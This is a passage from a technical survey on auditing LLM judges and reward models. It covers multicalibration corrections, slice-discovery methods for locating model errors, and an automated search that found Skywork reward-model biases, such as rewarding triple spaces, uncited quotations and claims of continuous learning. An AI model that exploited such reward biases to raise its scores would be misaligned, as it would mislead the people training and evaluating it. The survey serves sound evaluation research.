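In an appendix, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* tests 1,000 groups generated from embeddings of the prompt and both responses. CaLLM reduced the worst error by a median of 52%, compared with 25% for the best bias-specific method. The uncorrected judge's errors make this result less convincing as evidence about hidden groups. On Chatbot Arena, its worst error was 16.11 points for the position groups, the family groups and the 1,000 generated groups. On PPE, it was 15.01 for all three. This suggests that the worst "group" was the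 same set of pairs each time, probably the whole test set. If so, much of the 52% comes from fixing overall miscalibration. The paper doesn't report how Platt scaling did on the generated groups, which would have settled the question.

Another appendix reports how well trees can identify the named groups from CaLLM's inputs. Median accuracy was 98% for family, 92% for length and 76% for position. On PKU, accuracy for position was 50%, no better than guessing, but the position error still fell from 12.3 to 2.8 points. The paper presents this as support for the theorem, since a group can be protected without being recognizable. A simpler possible explanation is that the position groups on PKU are arbitrary, because both responses in a pair come from the same model and alphabetical order can't separate them. Platt scaling alone reduced the error to 5.3 points.

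### Why accuracy improved

CaLLM also raised the judge's accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. A second theorem gives conditions that guarantee an improvement. Accuracy changes only on pairs where the correction changes the winner. Suppose the correction moves the probability from 0.45 to 0.60 on 10% of pairs. If 0.60 is right, the new choice agrees with people on 60% of those pairs and the old one on 40%, which adds two points to overall accuracy. The guaranteed gain is the sum of such improvements, minus an allowance for imperfect multicalibration.

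Platt scaling raised accuracy by about 1.4 points, so the features account for most of the gain. But CaLLM learns from thousands of labeled pairs, and the embeddings contain a good deal of information about which model wrote each response, so it could learn that some models' responses usually win. That would improve accuracy without correcting any bias in the judge. A classifier trained on the embeddings alone would help separate these effects, but the paper doesn't include one. It also doesn't train the correction on one dataset and test it on another, where such shortcuts would be more likely to fail.

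The results extend to other models. With Qwen 2.5-7B as the judge, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 comparisons with the bias-specific methods. When it used a small separate embedding model instead of the judge's hidden states, it beat the best of those methods in 10 of 14 comparisons, although length errors increased on all five datasets.

### Applying the method to a trained reward model

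The theorems require only a predictor with outputs between 0 and 1, so a reward model's Bradley–Terry probability can replace the judge's stated confidence. The paper leaves models that score one response at a time to future work. Two details would need to change.

The first concerns groups of prompts. In the drug-dose example with randomly ordered responses, the error appears only after a split on both the topic and the prediction level. Decision trees choose splits one at a time, each for its immediate benefit, and neither split helps on its own if the model is calibrated overall. The trees could therefore miss a 25-point error even if the features include a prompt embedding.

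The second is that the corrected probabilities may depend on the order in which the responses appear. For example, a response might get a probability of 0.6 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second.

Both problems disappear if the auditor puts the response with the higher original score first, as before, and computes the embedding difference in that order. The auditor can then find the drug-dose error with a single split, and each pair has only one corrected probability. The order stays fixed because the original scores never change.

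Adding more signals could reveal more errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that combining a full panel of judges and calibrating the result on labelled data beat using only the most accurate judges, on four benchmarks that included reward-model evaluation. Even a judge that does worse than chance can help if its errors are predictable and its signal isn't redundant. Scores from other reward models could therefore be useful features for MCGrad, although Li measured average performance, not performance on hidden groups.

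### When no single score fits the corrected probabilities

CaLLM corrects each pair separately, so its corrections, like the patches described earlier, can produce probabilities that no set of reward scores fits. Scores can fit them only if, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero.

A simple length correction can break this rule. Suppose three responses of 100, 200 and 300 words are equally good, and people choose the shorter one 62% of the time in every pair, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. Scores that reproduce this rate for the two neighbouring pairs put the shortest response 0.98 ahead of the longest, which implies that people would choose the shortest 73% of the time instead of 62%. A scalar reward therefore has to be wrong on at least one pair, even though people's choices rank the three responses consistently.

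Disagreement between annotators can cause a worse conflict. If three people rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. A scalar reward does best by scoring all three responses equally, which predicts 50% for every pair. The log loss is then 0.057 higher per pair than it would be for predicting the true rates.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the representation doesn't distinguish between different responses. The agreement cost arises when the preferences that remain visible in the representation don't fit any single score. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings, MT-Bench and synthetic data, a more detailed representation reduced the embedding loss but increased the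 agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The best possible reward model could always ignore extra detail, so the increase in the total probably comes from how the rewards were fitted. Some errors that a richer representation exposes in an audit can't be repaired by any change to the scores.

For reinforcement learning, one option is to train a new reward model to match the corrected probabilities as closely as possible and then repeat the audit, because reducing the probabilities to a single score may bring back some of the group errors.

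Another option is to use several reward models and treat the share that favours a response as its probability of winning. Three models with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reproduce the two-thirds pattern exactly. Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models and found that they matched the annotators' vote shares better than any single deterministic model could, with most of the benefit coming from the first six. But a deterministic model can predict only unanimous votes, so this doesn't show an advantage over a Bradley–Terry model, which can predict a split. Averaging the ensemble's scores for reinforcement learning would also produce a single score, with the same limits as before.

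## Clustering errors into slices and testing whether the slices are real

Slice discovery looks for groups of inputs that a model handles badly and a person can describe, such as "drug-dose questions". In the running example, someone who reads 20 random disagreements between the reward model and the human labels will see about two from the 300-pair slice and probably won't notice a pattern. Clustering can put all 180 of the slice's disagreements side by side. However, researchers have tested these methods mostly on image classifiers and sometimes on toxic comments, and people often draw the wrong conclusion from the clusters.

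### The slice-discovery problem

*DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the task of slice discovery. The algorithm receives a trained classifier and labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. It returns slicing functions, each of which marks whether an example belongs to a slice. The definition assumes that the data contain true slices. The examples in each true slice share a concept that an expert would recognize, and the classifier does worse on them than on other examples by more than a set margin. The algorithm succeeds if, for every true slice, it returns a slicing function that picks out mostly examples from that slice.

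One example is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so many of the positive training images show one, and the classifier learns to rely on the drain. It then misses patients who haven't been treated yet. The slice is "collapsed lung without a drain", but the hospital may not have recorded which images show drains.

A slicing function may use the label as well as the input, whereas group membership in a multicalibration audit depends only on what is known before anyone labels the example. With the label, a slice-discovery algorithm can sort examples by whether the model got them right, which helps it find errors but also makes its slices easy to misread.

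### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. Embed: turn each input into a vector z with a model such as CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space.
2. Slice: fit a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of clusters. Each cluster has its own average embedding and spread, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ.
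3. Describe: average the embeddings in a cluster and subtract the average embedding of its most common class. Then choose, from thousands of candidate phrases, the one whose embedding best matches the result.

The subtraction in the third step stops every cluster of misjudged bird photographs from getting the name "bird". The second step chooses the clusters that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

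where i runs over the examples and j over the clusters. The factor P(z | j) rewards clusters of similar inputs, and the last two factors reward clusters whose members have the same label and the same prediction, such as "no bird, but the classifier predicted one". The exponent γ sets the balance. If it is zero, Domino ignores errors and simply clusters by content. If it is very large, Domino sorts the examples by type of error and ignores content.

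To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They introduced each fault by making one kind of example rare, by correlating the label with an irrelevant feature, or by mislabelling some examples. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of fault.

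The choice of embedding had a large effect. For classifiers trained on photographs, external embeddings beat the classifier's own last layer by nearly 15 points of precision, measured on the ten examples that best fit each slice. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on an irrelevant feature, because its last layer then has to represent that feature. A reward model's last layer may therefore be good for finding biases towards length or formatting, but poor for finding distinctions that the model ignores.

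The mixture model wasn't always necessary. On slices caused by an irrelevant feature, a baseline that only sorted photographs by true label and predicted label did better than Domino. The type of error nearly identified the slice there. An auditor can't count on that with preference pairs, because every error is of the same type, in which the response people preferred got the lower score.

### Other spaces and other measures of coherence

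Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes images that share a true class and compresses the classifier's representation of each to two numbers. It adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third number and clusters the images on all three. It then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

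This ranking favours large clusters. In the running example, the 300-pair slice has 180 errors and an error rate of 60%, for a score of 108. A cluster of 4,000 ordinary pairs with an error rate of 18% has 720 errors and a score of 130, so it would rank higher even though nothing unusual is wrong with it.

Neither Domino nor PlaneSpot measures coherence directly. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of coherence that needs no labelled slices. A slice's manifold compactness is the average number of each member's k nearest neighbours in an embedding space that are also in the slice. With k = 10, a slice has a compactness of 6 if six of each member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice. A random 3% of the data would have a compactness of about 0.3.

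Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximizes

Σᵢ wᵢ·lossᵢ + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ·wⱼ·qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is among the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to at most a share α of the data. Suppose λ is 0.1. An isolated error with a loss of 1.5 adds 1.5 to the total. An example with a loss of only 0.2 adds 1.8 if it has eight links to members of the slice and eight links from them. MCSD can therefore include examples that the model got right when they lie among errors, which makes the slice more representative. But the auditor has to choose α in advance, and MCSD returns a slice of that size even if the model has no systematic fault.

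On 886 public test cases from the Domino benchmark, 47% to 61% of the ten examples that MCSD ranked highest belonged to the planted slice, depending on the type of fault. The range was 36% to 53% for the Domino method and 18% to 29% for PlaneSpot. MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weaker evidence because its objective includes compactness.

### Starting from tags or concepts

Another approach is to describe the examples before looking for errors. *HIBUG2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) does this for images. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, and lists possible values for each, called tags. It then tags every image. A slice is a combination of tags, such as "white teddy bear, not holding anything", so it has a description from the start.

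The number of combinations grows quickly, but adding a tag can never make a slice larger. HiBug2 therefore drops any slice with fewer than ten images and builds larger combinations only from the slices that remain. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times as fast as checking every possibility. HiBug2 then removes any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains it, because the extra tag doesn't help explain the errors.

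On photographs of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 found 1,086 slices on which the classifier ResNet18 was at least 20 points less accurate than it was overall. That is too many to read, and some are probably noise. ResNet18 was 78% accurate on a separate test set. If it were that accurate on every slice, about 5% of slices with ten images would still meet the 20-point criterion by chance. But at least some of the slices were real. When Chen and colleagues retrained ResNet18 with 500 extra images chosen from its worst slices, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 images chosen at random.

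Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a classifier that has descriptions built in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the slices as follows:

1. Take the examples that the classifier got wrong. Change each predicted concept in turn and keep the concepts that affect the predicted class most.
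2. Cluster the errors by their scores on those concepts.
3. For each cluster, report the concepts whose change would do most to move its members to another cluster.

The paper compares the methods on four image datasets with known faults. The scores are the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the matching planted slice, for concept bottleneck models whose two stages trained together:

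| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

CB-SLICE also found a fault that nobody had planted. On MNIST-Sum, where the task is to add two handwritten digits, the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2.

The method needs labels for the concepts, and ordinary reward models don't predict named concepts. It could apply to a reward model that first rates qualities such as correctness and verbosity and then combines the ratings into a score. It would still miss faults that involve qualities the model doesn't rate.

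### What researchers have tried on text

There is less evidence on text. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that language models have high error rates on sizeable groups of questions, so there are groups for clustering to find. *AIA²* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in models that pick out names in text, explains why a method needs both content and behaviour. Clustering by content alone ignores what the model does, and clustering by the model's output alone groups unrelated texts together.

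Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, with a BERT model that classifies comments as toxic or not:

| Accuracy of the classifier | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 61.2% | 90.9% |
| MCSD's slice | 25.2% | 60.8% |
| Domino's slice | 56.1% | 87.9% |
| PlaneSpot's slice | 46.3% | 96.5% |

Domino's slices were only slightly worse than average, and PlaneSpot's slice of non-toxic comments was better than average. Methods that work on photographs may therefore fail on text. To describe the toxic slice, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from the toxic comments as a whole. ChatGPT described the slice as detailed discussions that criticized conservatism and defended marginalized groups. The researchers concluded that the classifier tends to miss toxicity in comments that favour minorities. This is plausible,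 but confirming it would require measuring the classifier's accuracy on all toxic comments of that kind, not only those in the slice.

A person can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to recognize members of a slice from the internal representations of the open language model Llama 3.1 8B. The algorithm chooses a comment, an annotator says whether it belongs to the slice, and the algorithm updates the classifier. Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about worked better than choosing at random. For the slice of comments that readers had marked "disagree", the best classifier recognized membership with 85.8% accuracy after training on 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

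The paper doesn't report what share of comments belonged to that slice, which makes the 85.8% hard to interpret. If 80% of the comments were outside the slice, always answering "no" would score 80%. Slices based on identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels to recognize. In the main comparison, recognition of some slices based on readers' reactions, including "disagree" and "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. This is probably because comments in an identity slice share vocabulary, while people can disagree with a comment about anything. Errors that depend on tone or reasoning may be similarly hard to find in preference data.

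Zhang and colleagues defined the slices in advance, so their experiment measured how efficiently a classifier can learn a known slice but didn't test whether an algorithm can discover a new one.

### Planted failures and false discoveries

A benchmark built from ordinary photographs can't measure false discoveries properly, because a slice that matches no planted fault may still reflect a real fault. Plumb and colleagues therefore created SpotCheck, which generates simple images of coloured shapes and trains a classifier to detect whether each contains a square. To plant a fault, they mislabel every training image that has a chosen combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The classifier is then wrong on nearly all images with that combination and right on 99% of the others, so they know all of its faults.

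They measure the discovery rate, which is the share of planted faults that the returned slices cover, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of returned slices that match no planted fault. On SpotCheck, at least 80% of a slice had to belong to the fault, and the matching slices together had to contain at least 80% of it. For a second test on photographs from the COCO dataset, they lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table includes Spotlight and Barlow, two earlier methods:

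| Method | Faults found, SpotCheck | False discoveries, SpotCheck | Faults found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, despite the easier thresholds. They also found a smaller share of the faults when a model had more of them, often because they merged several faults into one slice. Most were also worse at detecting narrowly defined faults. PlaneSpot came first in both tests but last among the methods that Yu and colleagues compared on the Domino benchmark, so these rankings are a poor guide to which method would work best on a reward model.

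The low false discovery rates are even less likely to carry over. On SpotCheck, nearly every error belongs to a planted fault, so a cluster of errors is very unlikely to be a false discovery. In the running example, only 9% of the disagreements belong to the slice. The other 1,746 are spread over the rest of the data and could form clusters that look meaningful. The SpotCheck figures also exclude every run in which a method found no planted fault.

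### What people conclude from a slice

A slice is useful only if someone can work out from it where the model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a ResNet-18 model to detect objects in COCO photographs, then used Domino and PlaneSpot to produce 20 slices each. They also made 20 baseline slices from randomly chosen errors. Each student saw the top 20 images from 12 slices and wrote a hypothesis for each, describing a group on which the model did badly. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

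To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues collected photographs that matched the description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object overall. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 hypotheses. Those from Domino were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The 44 hypotheses they couldn't check probably described rarer groups, so the study is less informative about small slices, which auditors most need help finding.

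Coherence was a poor sign that a hypothesis was correct. Students said their description matched about 13 of the 20 images in slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, compared with 9 for the random errors, and they found the algorithms' slices easier to describe. But among those slices, the correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was only 0.06. Hypotheses with at least 15 matching images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about these slices.

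Students also interpreted the same slice differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one that showed broccoli on pizza, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A single description from a person or a language model is therefore only one possible reading of a slice.

### How a sound group can produce a bad slice

Coherence doesn't show that a slice is real, because an algorithm can pick only the errors out of a group on which the model does well. Plumb and colleagues describe a classifier that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. If an algorithm returns only the 10% that the classifier got wrong, the slice is perfectly coherent and the classifier's accuracy on it is zero. A user would wrongly conclude that the classifier can't handle zebras with people.

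Domino's formula can actively reward this. Suppose a test set has 500 pairs about travel, and the reward model agrees with people on 410 of them (82%), the same rate as elsewhere. With the higher-scored response first, the prediction is always the same, so only the label varies. Domino could fit one cluster to these pairs, or it could fit two clusters in the same region of the embedding space, one with the 410 agreements and one with the 90 disagreements. Leaving out the embeddings, which contribute equally to both fits, the average log-likelihood per pair is:

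One cluster: γ · (0.82 · ln 0.82 + 0.18 · ln 0.18) = −0.47γ

Two clusters: 0.82 · ln 0.82 + 0.18 · ln 0.18 = −0.47

In the second case, each label is certain within its cluster, so γ has no effect. The two fits are equally good when γ is 1, but two clusters score higher under the formula whenever γ is larger. Domino then returns a slice of 90 travel questions with 0% agreement, although the reward model is no worse on travel than on anything else.

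Testing the slice on held-out data doesn't solve this problem if its membership rule uses the label. On new pairs, the rule would again put the disagreements in the bad cluster, and the slice would again show 0% agreement. The auditor should instead assign new pairs to clusters by their embeddings alone. The two travel clusters are then indistinguishable, and both show 82% agreement. The rule can also use the reward model's score, because it is known before anyone labels the pair.

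Methods that cluster only errors, such as CB-SLICE, have no correct examples from which to calculate an error rate. One of the planted slices in the Waterbirds data is land birds photographed against water, and Konforti and colleagues report that the classifier gets about 80% of these birds right. A cluster of the errors can help explain why it misclassifies the rest, but would greatly exaggerate how often it fails on the group.

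The same mistake is possible when a language model sorts errors into categories. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) examines 913 ranking errors by a model trained to predict which statement a person would prefer. GPT-4o sorted the errors into six preset categories and attributed 61% of them to surface similarity between texts. But this doesn't show that surface similarity makes an error more likely, because it may be just as common among the cases the model ranked correctly.

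HiBug2 avoids this kind of selection because it tags images without considering whether the model got them right. Every image with a given combination of tags counts towards the slice's accuracy. The worst of many slices can still look bad by chance, but testing it on fresh data will reveal that, since slice membership doesn't depend on the label.

### Describing the group and measuring it again

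For the other methods, the remedy is to describe the slice in writing, find every new example that matches the description and measure the model's performance on all of them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that automates the search for matching texts. A user types a criterion such as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns it into a question ("Is the text related to Muslims?"), adds a few worked examples and has a language model answer the question for every text. This finds texts that a keyword search would miss. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews that were about location.

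Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known slices from four datasets of comments and reviews. Classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the slices. SemSlicer's versions of the slices revealed all seven and wrongly flagged one other. For 6,000 comments, the most accurate automatic setting cost about $1.70 per slice, while crowdworkers would have cost about $432. The test shows that SemSlicer can check a good description, but it doesn't measure how often a discovery algorithm leads to one, because none of the slices came from such an algorithm.

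Imperfect matching makes a real fault look smaller. If a share π of the pairs that the language model selects belong to the slice in the running example and the rest are ordinary pairs, measured agreement is 40π + 82(1 − π) percent, so the gap shrinks from 42 points to 42π. It shrinks most for small slices. If the language model selects 90% of the slice's 300 members and 5% of the other 9,700 pairs, it selects 270 members and 485 non-members. Only 36% of the selected pairs then belong to the slice, and the gap shrinks to 15 points.

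SemSlicer's results show the same weakness. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of selected texts that belong to the slice and the share of the slice's texts that were selected, was 85% on a dataset where each slice made up 12% to 15% of the texts. On CivilComments, where the slices made up 0.5% to 2.9%, it was 57%. Some of that shortfall comes from errors in the reference labels. Yang and colleagues reread 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have selected wrongly for four of the CivilComments slices, and judged that 24 did belong.

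Measuring again can also show that the description needs to change. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts related to gender, received many that merely contained gendered pronouns, and then realized they wanted texts about power imbalances. Someone describing a slice of preference pairs could easily make the same mistake, such as writing "medical questions" when the fault affects only questions about doses.

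### Applying the method to preference pairs

No published study appears to have clustered a reward model's errors and then tested the clusters on new pairs. The closest work may be *RewardExplainer* (2026), which clusters explanations of a reward model's choices. It generated explanations for 100 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, grouped similar ones and used GPT-5.5 to combine them into 15 general patterns. One was a preference for responses that end by restating their main point. These patterns describe what the model rewards, whether or not people agree with its choices, so they are possible biases and not slices of errors.

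An audit of a reward model could combine the methods as follows:

1. Take labelled pairs that the reward model didn't train on, put the higher-scored response first and correct the overall calibration.
2. Represent each pair by an embedding of the prompt and the difference between the embeddings of the two responses.
3. Run MCSD with the excess loss from the earlier audit, (y − p)(1 − 2p), in place of the ordinary loss.
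4. Show several people, or a language model, members of each slice alongside similar pairs from outside it, and collect more than one description.
5. Have a language model find matching pairs in new data without seeing any human labels, and have a person confirm the matches.
6. Collect several human votes on each confirmed pair, and compare the rate of agreement with the reward model's average confidence.

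Using the excess loss in the third step keeps the search from returning slices that only reflect differences in taste. MCSD can use this loss easily because it needs only a number for each example. Domino and PlaneSpot would need more adaptation. PlaneSpot, for instance, detects errors as low confidence in the correct class. With preference pairs, the equivalent is the probability that the reward model gave to the response people chose, so slice membership would again depend on the label.

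The pairs from outside the slice in the fourth step help people notice what is specific to the slice. Most tools retrieve examples that support a user's hypothesis, so Johnson and colleagues suggest showing users examples that contradict it. If a slice seems to consist of travel questions, a few travel questions on which the reward model agreed with people would quickly raise doubts about that description. A description can also mention the scores, as in "the higher-scored response is vaguer", because the scores are available for any new pair.

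Most of the labelling work comes in the last step. If a slice makes up 3% of the data, 10,000 new pairs would contain about 300 of its members, and only the confirmed matches need human votes. If the language model is as imprecise as in the calculation above, a person has to read about 755 pairs to confirm 270 members, which is still less work than judging which response is better in all 10,000.

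Starting from tags would be simpler than clustering when the auditor can list plausible attributes, because the slices already have descriptions and include the pairs that the reward model got right. But tags can reveal only faults that involve a listed attribute, so clustering is most useful for suggesting attributes that nobody thought to list. An auditor could make each new attribute a tag, apply it to every pair and measure it like the others.

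## Searching for reward-model biases that can be described in words

After clustering errors, someone has to work out what the members of a slice have in common. An audit can instead start from a description. A language model proposes an attribute, such as "has extra spaces between words", and edits responses to add it, and the auditor checks whether the reward model then scores them higher. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated this search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* and ran it on a leading open reward model. Unlike most work on slice discovery, theirs tested a real reward model, but it used an LLM judge, not human votes, as the reference.

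### Two measurements on each edited pair

An attribute is a written description of a feature that a response either has or lacks. To test an attribute A, a language model makes the smallest edit that adds A to a response. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt that should differ only in A. Wang and colleagues then measure two things:

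R(A) = average of r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)

J(A) = share of pairs on which the judge picks the version with A, counting a tie as half

An attribute A counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours it. The method needs only the reward model's scores, so an outsider could run it without access to the model's internals.

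### The search loop

The search runs separately on each topic, such as "questions about political events or figures":

1. Propose: six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model sees several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and lists features that separate high scores from low ones. After merging similar proposals, the search keeps 64.
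2. Edit and measure: GPT-5-mini adds each attribute to responses to 16 prompts (32 in later rounds). The search computes R(A), discards the weakest attributes, and computes J(A) for the rest.
3. Select: keep the attributes closest to the Pareto frontier, the set that no other attribute beats on both measurements.
4. Mutate: a language model writes four variations of each surviving attribute. The variations and the survivors go back to step 2.

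The instructions in the first step never mention reward models, because mentioning them might prompt the language model to repeat well-known biases. The search also reverses the scores it shows, so the favoured answers appear to be the bad ones. This steers the proposals towards undesirable features.

After five rounds, ten attributes remain per topic. Wang and colleagues test these on new prompts with three rewriting models: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. An attribute passes if both preferences are significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. The researchers then remove near-duplicates and attributes that people wouldn't mind, and test the rest again on prompts not used in any earlier step.

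### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, or Skywork-V2-8B for short, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics reached the final test. Ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge at the 1% level. These are six of the ten, with the range of results across the three rewriters:

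| Topic | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| The model's consciousness | Brief explanations of terms in parentheses | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% |
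| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

A reward difference of 1.2 corresponds to a predicted preference of 77%, so these effects are large enough to matter.

The triple-space bias shows why mutation helps. None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, but one contained a typo, which led to the attribute "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". That attribute lowered the reward (−0.40), and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it even more (−0.76). The variation after that, extra spacing, raised it (+0.91), and triple spacing followed. A search that dropped every attribute with a negative effect would have stopped at the typos.

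The result in the last row of the table is weaker than its significance suggests. The final test requires the reward model and the judge each to show an effect with at least two of the three rewriters, but not necessarily the same two. For "describes mistakes that get people caught", the reward model clearly favoured the edits by GPT-5-mini and Claude, while the judge clearly disfavoured those by GPT-5-mini and Grok, so they clearly disagreed about only one rewriter's edits. The same is true of another of the ten biases, encouraging believers in a conspiracy theory to document their observations. Seven of the other eight hold with all three rewriters.

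### A preference that reverses between topics

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 measurements for each. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 on conspiracy theories and 2.31 on questions about the model's consciousness. They lowered it by 2.20 on Python debugging, 2.34 on explanations of science and 3.68 on workplace emails. The effect was clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on seven and unclear on two. The plain average over the 20 topics is about +0.07, so a test on an even mixture of them would have shown almost no effect.

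Lists gave a similar result. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, adding list formatting changed the reward by 0.02, with a margin of error of 0.14. On 64 prompts that asked for how-to guides, it raised the reward by 2.30, with a margin of 0.28. Even if lists affect the reward only on how-to prompts, the two results are compatible as long as those prompts make up less than about 7% of the broad mixture. This is good evidence that a reward model can have a strong preference on one subpopulation that doesn't show up in the average. It isn't evidence of an error, because people may well want numbered steps in a how-to guide.

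Other work also suggests that biases depend on the kind of prompt. *UNMASK* (2026), an automatic method for finding shortcuts in text data, searched each part of RewardBench 2 for superficial cues that separate chosen from rejected responses. The strongest were apologetic refusals in the safety part, an instructional opening in mathematics and section headers in responses to factual questions. These cues are properties of the benchmark, and the paper didn't test whether any reward model relies on them.

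Wang and colleagues searched for open-ended attributes, but only within 20 topics that they wrote by hand. Language models then generated the prompts. The researchers had tried to form topics from public chat logs, but found it hard to get coherent, non-toxic clusters that covered a wide range of uses. The search could therefore discover that a bias affects a listed topic, but not that it affects an unlisted group, such as prompts in a particular dialect.

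It also missed biases on the listed topics. The triple-space bias was stronger on conspiracy theories and questions about consciousness than on politics, but the search found it only in the politics run, apparently because a typo happened to appear there. An auditor should therefore take every attribute found on one topic and test it on all the others.

To search without a list of topics, the auditor could add an attribute to responses across a broad set of prompts, record the change in reward for each, and fit a regression that predicts the change from an embedding of the prompt. This works like the earlier audits, but with reward changes in place of residuals. The auditor would need human labels only to determine whether a preference is a mistake.

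### Planted biases and flat search

To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards three attributes: opening with a word such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used the same reward model in both roles. When a response had the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to its score in the first role and subtracted the same amount in the second. They also added random noise to both scores to represent other influences on the reward.

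This experiment tested only the first step of the search, with ten trials per condition. The language model often proposed the right attribute even when noise nearly hid the bonus. This suggests that the proposals come partly from general knowledge of what reward models tend to favour, and all three planted biases are well known. The success rate was highest when a good share of the sampled responses had the attribute and a good share lacked it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about biases that are both rare and unfamiliar, which are the ones an auditor most needs help finding.

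They also compared three ways of spending a budget of 320 attributes: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a flat search that proposed all 320 at once. Six topics produced attributes that passed validation. On these, the five-round search generally scored best and the flat search worst, using a score that adds up the bias strengths and discounts similar attributes. The researchers ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence. Varying the survivors may also not explain all of the difference, because the multi-round searches retested surviving attributes on new prompts, which removes some that had looked good by chance.

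### Edits that change more than one thing

A counterfactual pair measures the effect of an attribute only if the edit changes nothing else, and language models tend to fix other flaws in text they rewrite. To test how much this matters, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos lower the reward, but the first letter shouldn't affect it. When GPT-4o rewrote a review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, so the reward rose, in one example from −7.6 to −5.6. From a simple before-and-after comparison, one would wrongly conclude that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

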